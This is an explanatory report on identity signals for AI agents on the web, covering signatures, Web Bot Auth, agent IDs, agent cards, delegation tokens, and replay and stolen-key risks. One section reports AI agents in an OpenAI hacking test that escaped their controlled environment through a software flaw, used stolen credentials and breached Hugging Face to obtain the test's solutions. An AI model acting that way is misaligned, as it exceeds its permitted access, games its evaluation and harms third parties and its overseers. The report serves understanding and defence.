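# Identity Signals for AI Agents and What Their Absence Should Mean

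## What a cooperative identity signal is

A cooperative identity signal is a sign that a party chooses to send so that others can identify the sender. A ship's flag and a courier's uniform are old examples. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions such as making web requests or purchases, have begun to send such signals, often as cryptographic signatures attached to their requests. Agents are not required to send them, and many website visitors send none.

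An online shoe shop might receive three requests within a minute to add the same pair of running shoes to a basket. One has a valid signature from a company well known for operating shopping agents. Another gives the same company's name, but its signature is invalid. The third has no signature, only a line of text that names Chrome as the sender's software.

Each request involves up to four parties. The user is the person or organisation the agent acts for, here a customer who wants shoes. The agent is the AI system that visits the shop. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent; someone who runs one on a home computer is both user and operator. The verifier is the party that receives and checks the signal, either the shop itself or a company such as Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for many websites.

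### Recognition with and without the sender's help

Non-cooperative identification means recognising a party from its behaviour or appearance, without its help. Armed forces use both cooperative and non-cooperative identification. An IFF set ("identification friend or foe") interrogates an aircraft by radio and checks its coded reply, while a lookout with binoculars needs no reply. On the web, detection software also identifies visitors without their help. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe Precursor, a Cloudflare product that runs a script in the visitor's browser and tracks the cursor throughout the visit. People speed up and correct their cursor movements in a rhythm that bot developers can copy only at some expense. In one 24-hour period, Precursor made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 zones (roughly, websites).

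Detection works without the sender's cooperation, but it makes mistakes. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a University of Bamberg study in which detector errors caused "soft blocks", which hinder visitors without refusing them outright, at rates of 7% to 15% on real traffic. Agents that imitate human browsing routinely evade detection. Even correctly identifying a visitor as automated may not help much, because legitimate and malicious automation use similar channels and workflows, as Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* reports from a study by the security company Thales.

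A cooperative signal saves the verifier this guesswork, but only for senders that want to be recognized, and only if others cannot easily copy the signal. The line of text naming Chrome fails the second condition because any program can send it. In June 2026, automated clients gave their browser as Chrome in 78.6% of requests and people in 68.3%, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), a data vendor's compilation of Cloudflare figures. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare*, describes a worse case, in which the largest AI crawler on Manic's own site turned out to be a program that hunts for exposed passwords and keys (a credential scanner), using a nonprofit's name.

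### What a signature check establishes

Signatures are meant to make that kind of copying hard. A public-key signature uses a pair of keys, which are in effect very large numbers. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The operator computes the signature, another number, from the private key and a message. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature fits the message. This check requires no secret, so the shop can verify signatures without being able to produce them.

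A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest such schemes, shows the arithmetic. Let the public key be the pair 33 and 3, and the private key 7. To sign the message 4, the operator raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The shop cubes 16, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the message. If somebody changes the message to 5 in transit, the shop still gets 4, which doesn't match, so the check fails. Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the private key, so real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which no publicly known method can factor in practice. Other schemes use different arithmetic to do the same job.

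A successful check shows only that a holder of the private key signed exactly this message. To identify the company behind the request, the shop needs separate evidence that the key belongs to that company, and even then the signer could be a thief who copied the key. The check also doesn't show when the operator signed. Unless the signed message includes a time or a one-off number, an eavesdropper can record the request and send it again. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), specifies such details for web requests by automated clients.

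### Four results of a check

The shoe shop's three requests gave three different results. In a fourth possible result, the shop receives a signature but has no way to check it.

| Result | What the verifier has | An innocent cause | A hostile cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | A signature that fits the message and the key | The operator signed the request as usual | A thief signed with a stolen key |
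| Failed | A signature that does not fit | A relay on the route altered a signed part of the request | An impostor put a made-up signature beside a known name |
| Unverifiable | A signature, but no means of checking it | The site that publishes the operator's key is down | The sender pointed to a key that does not exist |
| Absent | No signature | A person is using an ordinary browser | A scraper prefers to stay unrecognised |

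Software that sorts requests only into "valid" and "everything else" loses the distinction between a failed check and an unverifiable result. A failed check is evidence that something damaged that particular request or that somebody lied. Damage is common on the web. *Web Bot Auth*, Nottingham's slides for an IETF meeting in Madrid, lists relays and software libraries that modify request headers among the conditions a signing standard has to work under. An unverifiable result may reflect only the verifier's own situation. The same request could pass an hour later or with another verifier, so it is sensible to try again first.

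Requests with no signature come from a much larger and more mixed group. Nottingham's slides also require that browsers keep working without changes, so people send no signature either. A shop that rejected every request without a valid signature would turn away nearly all its human customers. If it instead treated all those requests as unsigned, it would overlook an impostor who had just tried to pass as a company it knows. The impostor can then come back with no signature, so a record of the failed attempt may be the only trace the shop gets.

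### Five claims that one signature can seem to prove

Even the valid result establishes less than it appears to. Before it sells the shoes, the shop might want to know who sent the request, for whom, with what authority, with what intent, and whether the sender will behave well. Each of these five questions needs its own evidence, but words like "verified" and "trusted" tend to blur them. In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a white paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Saadé (2026) separate the problem of who is acting from the problem of on whose behalf and under what delegated authority.

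The valid signature ties the request to the operator's key, which gives the shop good evidence of who sent it but does not identify the customer. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes "signed agents" as agents that an end user generally directs, while the platform they run on does the signing. Requests from a million customers can therefore carry one company's signature. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (November 2026) still describes this gap, in which agents act for millions of people but servers see only intermediaries, which hide the user. The IETF group's remit, as quoted in an IETF use-cases draft (2026), is to authenticate automated clients and give websites more information about their operators, and it does not mention users.

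Even if the operator proves which customer the agent serves, the customer may not have authorised the order. For example, the customer may have told the agent to spend no more than €80, and the shoes cost €140.

The shop might also receive proof of authority, such as a signed instruction from the customer to buy ten pairs at up to €140 each. The instruction would look the same whether the customer was buying for a running club, planning to buy up a limited edition and resell it, or planning to claim falsely that the parcel never came. As Cloudflare says, "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", and a person using an ordinary browser could have the same plans.

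Even if the agent is acting for the running club and the club's intent is honest, the agent can still mistake a slow page for a failed order and buy the ten pairs six times. Tang and Saadé observe that the path from instruction to outcome is no longer fully predictable with such systems, and that nobody can list all the possible actions beforehand. They recommend treating authorisation as revocable, so that it can change with the agent's observed behaviour and circumstances.

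Good evidence about future behaviour comes mostly from a record of past behaviour. Lee and Elmore explain that Cloudflare grants "Verified" status to bots that declare themselves honestly and do not abuse the trust they have earned. A signature can help show that a bot has declared itself honestly, but detecting abuse requires continued observation. They also separate risk, which is how likely a given request is to do harm, from trust, which builds up over time through reputation. A proven identity helps indirectly by giving the record of a bot's behaviour a fixed name. That record can still be muddled because, as Lee and Elmore find, a single visit often passes from a person to an agent and back, such as when someone browses a shop and leaves the checkout to an assistant.

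### How much of the web's traffic is automated

This matters largely because automated visitors are common, though their share depends heavily on what is counted. According to TechnologyChecker's reading of Cloudflare's public data, automated clients made 35.49% of all requests on the company's network in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier. But Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), published on 30 September, put the automated share at more than half of the traffic reaching sites on the same network.

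The likely explanation is that the percentages are shares of different totals. *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced in June that automated systems made 57.4% of requests for web content. In November 2025, the company had expected automated requests to overtake human ones in the second half of 2027. The chart behind such figures covers requests for HTML, the text of web pages, according to the label quoted by Affiverse, a marketing site. A person's browser also fetches a page's images, scripts and fonts, which many crawlers skip. If automated clients fetched only pages, and each page a person opened took 2.4 requests in total, 57% of page requests would be about 35% of all requests. In May, Cloudflare (2026) added a filter that lets anyone view the split by content type.

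Other companies measure different sets of traffic. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) gives an automated share of more than 53% for 2025, up from 51% the year before. Imperva counts traffic to the applications it defends, where bots concentrate, according to TechnologyChecker. Fastly, which like Cloudflare carries traffic for websites, found 29% in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Manila Times' *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says* (2026). That is within about a percentage point of Cloudflare's figure for all requests in the same quarter.

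The figures probably vary more because the companies count different things than because large numbers are good for business. All these companies sell protection against bots, and Cloudflare also sells site owners the means to charge agents for access, so they all have a reason to report large numbers, but some report low ones.

These shares also cover more than AI agents. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* defines bot traffic as any non-human traffic, including search-engine crawlers, which have been around for decades. HUMAN Security, another seller of bot protection, found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, or almost eightyfold, according to Osmonbekov. That traffic was still a tiny percentage of the total in 2025, as *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* notes from the same company's data. It has kept growing since, and Pogorelec (2026),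 in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports a 41.5% rise in AI agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026, as measured by DataDome, which also sells bot protection. The number of requests also differs from the number of visitors, because one person's research agent may run some 20 searches for a single question, as an engineer remarks in IBM's *The web's top user?*.

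More fundamentally, these shares rest largely on non-cooperative identification, so an agent that browses like a person is counted as human. A change in the detector can also look like a change in traffic. Cloudflare's automated share jumped by about two points in the United States, Germany and Singapore on the same day, 24 September 2026, and TechnologyChecker suspects a new classification rule. The figures are good evidence that automated traffic is large and growing, but they don't reliably show how many unsigned visitors are agents.

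### What silence tells a receiver, and what to do about it

The shoe shop's inference about the sender of the unsigned request should depend on how often honest and hostile senders each leave off the signature. Its treatment of the sender, meaning what it lets the sender do, should also depend on the downsides of each action.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose 1 in 100 requests is hostile, and the rate is the same among unsigned requests, so the shop learns nothing from a missing signature. Showing a product page to a hostile visitor costs a fraction of a cent, so the shop should show it. A request to change the delivery address on a paid order has the same 1 in 100 chance of being hostile, but granting a hostile one could cost the shop €140, which makes the expected loss €1.40 per request. If asking for a code sent to the customer's phone costs 10 cents in messages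 and lost patience, the shop should ask.

A shop might also serve unsigned requests even when silence is quite informative. If half of all unsigned requests for product pages came from scrapers, the shop might still serve them because each page takes few resources to serve and a block would drive off real customers. People disagree about whether a receiver should go further and presume that unsigned agents are hostile. But even if silence is weak evidence, it doesn't follow that unsigned senders should have full access, since a shop can limit what they do without believing that they mean harm.

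## Agent IDs and declarations of intent

A valid signature gives the shoe shop a key and, with further evidence, a company's name. An agent ID adds information about the agent itself. It identifies an agent, or one running copy of it, and is linked to facts that a receiver may want to know. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the idea and compares an agent ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane and lets a regulator look up its maintenance and incident history.

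### What an ID identifies

Chan and colleagues propose giving an ID to each "instance", roughly one chat session with one user. Sessions with the same system can behave differently because their users gave different instructions, or because an attacker hijacked one of them. The ID would have two parts, one shared by all sessions of a system and one unique to the session. If a shopping agent starts sending malformed orders, the shop can block that session and report it to the operator without blocking the operator's other customers.

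An ID can link to facts about the session, the whole system or the user. For a first version, Chan and colleagues suggest linking to a system card (the developer's description of a system and its test results), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that started this one or were started by it. They imagine a scammer's agent that starts several sub-agents with different operators and has each phone victims. The police could use the linked IDs to trace one sub-agent back to the first agent and its user. The ID would include the user's identity only where the stakes are high, for example when a company's agent works with critical infrastructure.

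Operators would issue IDs for the agents they run. Chan and colleagues expect the incentive to come from the parties that deal with these agents. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID before an agent makes a large transfer. Websites could accept fewer requests per minute from agents without one. Large companies could avoid agents without IDs, much as browsers warn people about sites without encryption.

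A receiver can rely on an ID only if it came from the named issuer, nobody altered it on the way, and it belongs to the agent that presented it. Existing cryptography can help with all three, but the receiver still has to trust the issuer. Even an honest issuer can attach outdated facts. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. They also acknowledge that users could lend each other IDs and that receivers might ignore them. A forged ID could also lead to accusations against an innocent user, so they advise investigators not to rely on an ID alone.

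*Visibility into AI Agents*, a paper on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website, treats identifiers as one of three measures, alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. IDs are not much use without the other two, because an incident database stays empty unless somebody records what agents do.

### Agent cards, registries and delegation tokens

The nearest thing in current use is the agent card, part of Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents from different companies work together. An operator publishes the card as a small file at a standard location on its website. *A2A agent cards*, on specification.website, lists the fields. The values below come from a sample card by the Agentic AI Foundation.

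| Field | Value in the sample | What a receiver can make of it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | "Sample Agent", for testing | Free text that the operator chose |
| Provider | A2A Samples, with a web address | The receiver can compare it with the site that hosts the card |
| Version | 1.0.0 | The operator decides when to change the number |
| Capabilities | Can stream results, cannot send notifications | The receiver can try it out |
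| Input and output modes | Text in, text and task status out | The receiver can try it out |
| Skills | "Say hi" | A claim about what the agent does well |
| Supported interfaces | A connection method and a network address | The receiver needs this to connect; the sample's address works only on the same computer |

The operator may also sign the card, which protects it against alteration. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines skills as things the agent "is likely to succeed at", and the operator decides which ones to list. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the protocol nor the registry of cards requires proof, so a person or a simple script could publish a card that claims full reasoning abilities. A registry is a directory where receivers look up cards or keys, and a listing is only as reliable as the checks the registry's owner makes before accepting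 it.

A card describes a service as a whole. None of the listed fields identifies a session, a user or a past incident, so the card leaves out much of what Chan and colleagues wanted. Delegation tokens, which are digital records of what a user has allowed an agent to do, provide some of the missing information. The shop's customer might give an assistant a token to spend up to €140 on shoes, and the assistant might give a price-comparing sub-agent a token that only permits reading product pages. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *AI Identity* that each handover may narrow the permissions but must never widen them.

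Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account, handles a single handover of access well, but that no deployed standard verifies a chain of several. They also cite figures that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. When two agents share a key, a receiver can't tell from the key which of them acted.

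### What a request is for

Some designers also want each request to state its purpose. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes five headers, which are labelled lines of text sent with a web request. In the paper's example, the Agent-Identity header contains the system and its version, "claude/sonnet-4". Agent-Represents contains "user/anonymous", but for other agents it might name an authenticated user or a subscriber. Agent-Intent contains "personal-use"; the other permitted values are search, training, commercial and research. Agent-Auth carries a delegation token, and Agent-Rate-Class gives the expected level of use.

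The proposal starts from the principle that an agent should get the same access as the person it acts for. Many sites now block personal assistants along with crawlers that collect training data, because they can't tell them apart. With the headers, a site could serve the assistant for free at a limited rate and ask the crawler's operator to negotiate a licence. But that gives the crawler's operator a good reason to falsely declare "personal-use".

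Bandara and colleagues want operators to sign the identity header and list their keys in a public registry. If an operator also signs the intent header, the site has good evidence that the operator stated "personal-use", but the signature doesn't prove that the statement is true. Signing makes a lie riskier, though, because the operator will find it hard to deny having made the statement if the truth comes out.

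Some purposes are easier to check than others. A site can turn "personal use" into a limit it can measure, such as 200 pages a day. An operator could get around that limit by spreading its requests over many sessions, so the site would have to count requests per operator. But an operator with a million honest users would also have a large total. Whether a page ends up as training data is harder to check, because it depends on what the operator later does with the page on its own machines. The site would need to audit the operator's records, or at least have a contract that penalizes lying. Otsuka and colleagues list verifying intent as one of five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes.

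### Do IDs make anyone answerable?

Even when an ID does little to predict what an agent will do, it may help establish who should answer for what it did. The argument is that nobody has to answer for harm done by an untraceable agent, and an ID closes this gap by linking the agent's act to an operator. This depends on the unstated premise that victims or the authorities can hold an operator to account once they know its name.

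The first premise is somewhat too strong, because investigators can also trace an agent through network addresses and payment records. Chan and colleagues concede that in their scam-call case, IDs might only save the police time. An ID links an agent to an operator only if it is genuine, the agent presents it, and the receiver keeps a record of it. As for the unstated premise, Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. Ordinary contract and negligence law may still reach an operator, but identifying the operator doesn't by itself settle who pays when a sub-agent exceeds its instructions.

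The argument is weakest for agents without a responsible operator. Someone who runs an agent at home has no company to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues encryption certificates to websites. This would let hobbyists keep access, but Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, and a similar check for agents would not identify the applicant. If a criminal runs an agent on a hacked server, an ID might lead to the server's innocent owner. If a company has closed and left an agent running, the ID leads to nobody. IDs therefore work best for established companies, which are usually the easiest operators to find even without IDs.

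### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had a responsible operator, but it took some time to find. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous agent system. The company had logged more than 17,000 events from the attack, but it didn't know which model was behind them and named no operator. It reported the breach to law enforcement.

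The operator was OpenAI, which didn't know this either. According to OpenAI's technical report, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to examine an internal test of its models' hacking skills. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the theft, and its investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the breach to get the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which drew on six days of work at OpenAI's premises, also attributes the hack to OpenAI's agents.

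The two companies identified the operator a week after the break-in ended, by matching traces the agents left behind. Requiring agents to show an ID would probably not have sped this up. The agents used other people's credentials, so checking them would have pointed to the wrong party. OpenAI could in principle have stamped an ID on all traffic leaving its test environment, but the agents got out by exploiting a flaw in the software meant to control that traffic.

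IDs for individual agents might have been more useful inside OpenAI, where many agents shared one credential for the server they escaped through. But OpenAI had some warning even without them. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious network scanning to a run of the same test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. Accountability in this case depended on OpenAI eventually investigating its own agents and coming forward, which a criminal group would have no reason to do.

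### The surveillance objection

An ID that helps investigators find an operator can also help others track a user. Chan and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Websites could record the IDs they see and follow an agent from site to site, as they do with people through cookies. Advertisers and political campaigns could learn a user's preferences from a long-running agent and then try to influence the agent. A hacker or a government could obtain the operator's records and connect IDs to names. Services might also rank users by traits that correlate with fraud and unfairly refuse some of them.

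In reply, they recommend IDs mainly for agents that make financial transactions or contact people, and they want services to keep admitting agents without IDs, perhaps at a lower rate. Operators could hide facts that a particular receiver doesn't need. Because each session has its own ID, starting a new session makes an agent harder to track but also separates it from its good record.

This is a good reply for ordinary browsing if services stick to it. But a site could set the limit for agents without IDs so low that an ID is compulsory in practice, and Chan and colleagues themselves expect pressure to attach more information once IDs exist. Anonymous credentials might ease the conflict, because they prove that an agent belongs to an approved group without showing which member it is.

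### How identity labels affect other agents

Agents increasingly work with other agents, and the labels they see can change how they behave. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma et al., 2026) tested this in two games with groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents, which ran on up to five families of freely downloadable language models, such as Qwen and Gemma. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In the other, they had to vote each other out until only a few remained. Every round, each agent voted and sent a message to two others. The group won or lost together, so no agent gained by favouring its own model family.

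The researchers ran each configuration 50 times and varied what the agents knew about one another. Some groups saw everyone's true model family, some saw false labels and some saw none. Factions formed along the labels in all 24 experiments with labels, and in none of the 12 without. When the labels were false, the factions largely followed the labels rather than the actual models. Arbitrary colour names also produced factions.

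Groups with true labels succeeded 81% of the time, and groups without labels 96%. The labeled groups also took 30% more rounds on average and generated 55% more tokens, the fragments of text that models produce. The size of the effect varied a lot. With labels, success fell from 100% to 96% when nine agents elected a leader, and from 82.5% to 50% when twelve agents played the elimination game.

Del Giudice and colleagues also asked the models which family they belonged to. With no label in their instructions, the models named the right family in 35% of answers. When the instructions contained a false label, the models repeated it in 78% of answers (186 of 240) and named their true family in 11%. They may have been following instructions, but a receiver who asks such an agent what it is would still get a wrong answer. An operator should therefore fill in an agent's ID from its own records,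 not from what the model reports about itself.

The researchers recommend hiding labels from the agents and keeping them in the software that coordinates the group, where people can still use them for audits. A shop could do the same by having its web server check a visitor's ID without passing it to the shop's sales agent. It's unclear how much the effect matters in ordinary commerce, since the games used fairly small models and the labels named model families, not companies or customers.

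### Proof that a model is taking part

A valid ID also doesn't show that an AI model is involved, because a simple script can use an operator's key too. This matters to services that cater for agents, because a script can submit junk almost for free, whereas running an agent costs money each time it reads a page or chooses an action. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes a test modelled on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. The service picks some facts at random, inserts them into a prepared story of roughly 600 to 1,100 words and asks a question about it. The service can compute the answer directly from the facts, but the visitor has to understand the story.

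Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens each. Two simple scripts scored 21% and 4%. If the service allows ten independent attempts, the better script would get in about 90% of the time (1 − 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.905). Requiring three correct answers in a row would cut its chance to about 1% per attempt, but would also turn away the average model about 10% of the time. Xu and Li suggest screening out the questions that simple scripts can solve.

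They also tried to recognise agents from how visitors moved around a mock shop, without any test. Four classifiers told people, bots and agents apart with an average accuracy of 95.8%, and all their errors confused bots with agents. The study had only twelve human participants, all from one institute, so the accuracy could well be lower on the open web.

The test by Xu and colleagues, aCAPTCHA, aims to keep out both people and scripts. It treats a visitor as an agent if the visitor can act, reason and remember information over several rounds, all within a time limit. A script lacks at least one of these abilities, and a person is too slow.

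A malicious agent can pass such tests as easily as an honest one. A script's owner can also pay for a model to pass the test once and then use the script for the remaining requests, as Xu and Li acknowledge. If one pass covers 1,000 requests, the 1,647 tokens come to less than two per request. More frequent tests would make this more expensive, but they would also raise costs for the operators of honest agents.

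## Signed requests and what a valid signature proves

An agent ID or a list of permissions is useful to the shoe shop only if the shop can connect it to the incoming request. Operators have long tried to do this with a line of text, a list of network addresses or a shared password, while Web Bot Auth uses a signature.

### Why the older identifiers fail

The user-agent string is a line of text that names the software that sent the request. Changing it in an ordinary copy of Chrome takes less than a minute, as Google pointed out in slides for an IETF meeting. Google's Gary Illyes says passing as Googlebot, the company's search crawler, takes 30 seconds (Rijo, 2026, *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says*). An agent may also have to use the string to present itself as an ordinary browser so that pages display properly, even though its operator wants sites to know that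 it is an agent.

Network (IP) addresses are harder to fake, because a website sends its reply to the address given in the request, and an impostor elsewhere never receives it. But many operators rent machines from cloud companies, which move addresses from one customer to the next. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current Web Bot Auth draft, describes how the cloud company and the operator both list the same address, with little to tie the operator's list to whoever rents the machine. An operator can buy its own addresses, but they are expensive and may come with a previous owner's bad reputation.

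Shared addresses also cause trouble for honest agents. Google's AI agents browse under the name Google-Agent, and shared addresses are one of six reasons sites still block it even after deciding to allow it, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google lists six ways sites still block its AI agent*.

A shared secret, such as a password that the agent sends with each request, works well enough between two partners. But an agent that visits a million websites would need a million separate secrets. If it used the same one everywhere, any of those sites could pose as the agent at the others. A key pair avoids both problems, because every site can check the agent's signatures with the same public key but can't use that key to sign.

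### One request from signing to checking

RFC 9421, published in February 2024, is the IETF's general standard for signing web requests. It lets a sender sign only chosen parts of a request, which is useful because relays may rewrite some parts on the way. Backman, Richer and Sporny (2020) already considered this problem in an early draft, *Signing HTTP Messages*. Web Bot Auth adds a short set of stricter rules to RFC 9421.

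Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant to look at running shoes. The assistant's operator owns the domain assistant.example, and the shop owns shop.example. The operator creates a key pair, keeps the private key, and publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed location on assistant.example. An entry can include start and end dates, and the sample entry in the draft is valid for 30 days.

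The assistant then sends this request (the long values are shortened):

```
GET /running-shoes HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796472000;expires=1796472060;
                 keyid="poqkLG...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:RdNFx5...:
```

| Part | Meaning |
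|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | Where the shop can find the operator's public keys |
| Signature-Input | What the signature covers, and on what terms |
| "@authority" | The signature covers the site's name, shop.example |
| "signature-agent" | It also covers the Signature-Agent value, so nobody can swap in another operator's address |
| created, expires | Noon on 5 December 2026 (UTC) and one minute later, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
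| keyid | A fingerprint computed from the public key, which tells the shop which key to use |
| tag | Marks the signature as Web Bot Auth, since RFC 9421 signatures have other uses |
| Signature | The signature itself |

The label "sig1" ties the three headers together, because a request can carry more than one signature.

To produce the signature, the assistant's software writes out the covered parts as a short text in a fixed layout, adds the times, fingerprint and tag, and signs the text with the private key. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare on its behalf, then checks the request in four steps:

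1. It looks for a stored key that came from assistant.example and has the right fingerprint.
2. If it has none, it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, which also confirms that the file comes from that domain.
3. It writes out the covered parts again, using the request as it arrived.
4. It checks the signature against this text with the public key, and makes sure the signature has not expired.

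If anyone changes a signed part of the request on the way, the text the shop checks won't match the text that was signed, and the check fails. The shop keeps the key for a while, so it doesn't have to fetch it again for most later requests.

A shop can also ask for a signature by refusing an unsigned request with a 403 error and listing the parts it wants signed. An ordinary browser can't comply, so this makes sense only for visitors that the shop already takes to be agents. To avoid slowing visitors down, Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* suggests sending the page at once, checking the signature afterwards and penalising the sender's future requests if the check fails. That would work for a product page but not for a change of delivery address, because the shop would already have changed the address by the time the check failed.

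### What a valid result proves

If the check succeeds, the shop knows that somebody who holds a key published at assistant.example signed the covered parts. In this example, those are the site's name, the address of the keys and the terms of the signature.

The shop can also recognise an operator it has dealt with before, even if the operator has since changed keys, because the identifier is the directory's address, not the key. To change keys, the operator adds the new one to the directory, leaves both there for a time and then removes the old one. The shop's records and limits stay attached to the address.

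As Meunier and Major stress, none of this shows who operates the agent, whether it is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request.

Anyone can register a domain and publish a key there. An impostor at assistant-deals.example would get a valid result under that name, so the shop has to learn from another source which domain belongs to the company it knows. The draft also lets operators publish keys at web addresses other than the fixed location. In that case, even the domain may do little to identify the operator, since a page on a hosting service could belong to any of its customers.

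Some companies that sign their requests claim a larger benefit. Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for other companies' agents, wrote that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions of our customer's agents". Browserbase may well vet its customers, but then the vetting is the evidence of good intentions, not the signature. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that a site will be able to learn from the web's new identity layer who is making a request, but not whether to allow it.

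An operator with a bad record can also abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. A shop gains more by rewarding addresses with good records than by blocking those with bad records, since a block lasts only until the owner registers a new domain.

Even when several parties sign a request, their signatures do not establish authorisation. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent uses a remote browser to fetch a page, and both the agent and the browser sign. The browser's signature covers the agent's, which shows that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature. It does not show that the agent allowed the browser to act on its behalf, and neither signature identifies Alice.

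The working group's charter, in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, rules out authenticating end users, tracking reputations and defining a vocabulary for what bots intend. Cloudflare is working separately on authenticating end users. Its Hashed User ID lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without shutting out the agent's other users, according to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. Cloudflare has also announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take the work to standards bodies, but has not named its members.

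Someone who runs an agent at home can also sign its requests if they have a domain, but a key used by only one person identifies that person at every shop. To protect privacy, Meunier and Major advise using keys that stand for a company, a role or a piece of software.

### Replaying a captured signature

A request can also carry a valid signature when the signature's owner never sent it. The signature in the example covers the name shop.example but not the page, so anyone who captures the headers can attach them to a different request to the same shop until the signature expires. If the shop gives the assistant a generous limit on page views, a thief could use the captured headers to download the catalogue, and the shop would blame assistant.example.

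Encryption hides the headers from outsiders on the network, but any relay that decrypts the traffic can read them, and so can anyone with access to logs that include them. Someone who copies these headers can't use them at another shop, because the assistant's signature covers the site's name.

The harm from a stolen signature depends heavily on its expiry time. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests roughly a minute because it does not check whether it has already received a signature. At ten requests a second, a thief could send 864,000 requests in 24 hours but only 600 in a minute.

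The operator can also sign more of the request:

| What the signature covers | What a thief can still send before it expires |
|---|---|
| The site's name | Any request to that site |
| The site's name and the method (here GET, which asks for a page) | A request for any page |
| The above and the path | A request for the same page with other options, such as a different shoe size |
| The method and the full address, options included | The same request, though with different content if it is an order |
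| The above and a digest (fingerprint) of the content | An exact copy |

An exact copy of a signed request can still do harm, because it can turn an order for one pair of shoes into an order for two. To prevent this, the signature needs to include a number used only once, called a nonce, and the shop has to reject any nonce it has seen before. A shop with several servers must share the list of used nonces between them, or a thief could use the same signature once on each server. Web Bot Auth allows nonces but does not require them.

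Meunier and Major keep the minimum low for practical reasons. Relays sometimes reorder the options at the end of an address, which breaks a signature over the full address. A digest requires software to hold a whole message in memory before sending it, and most automated requests only ask for a page, so they have no content to protect. These reasons are persuasive for a standard that has to suit the whole web, but a shop doesn't have to accept the same minimum for every request. It could serve product pages when the signature covers only the shop's domain name, and require the full address, a digest and a nonce for orders.

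### Stolen keys and unreachable directories

A thief who steals the private key can sign new requests, and Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. The operator can only delete it from the directory, and the deletion reaches each verifier when it next refreshes its copy. In the draft's sample directory, a copy lasts 24 hours. If the shop fetched its copy at 9:30 and the operator deletes the key at 10:00, the shop may keep accepting the thief's signatures until 9:30 the next morning. Meunier and Major call short signature lifetimes the only remedy that acts faster. But short lifetimes only limit how long a captured signature can be used, and a thief with the key can keep making new ones.

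Operators could tell verifiers to refresh their copies of the directory more often, but then an outage does more damage. If the directory is down when a copy expires, the verifier can no longer check the operator's genuine requests. If copies last 24 hours and expire at evenly spread times, a two-hour outage would affect about one verifier in twelve, but it would affect all of them if copies lasted only an hour. One verifier may also serve many sites, as Cloudflare does, so a single missed refresh can make genuine requests unverifiable across all of them.

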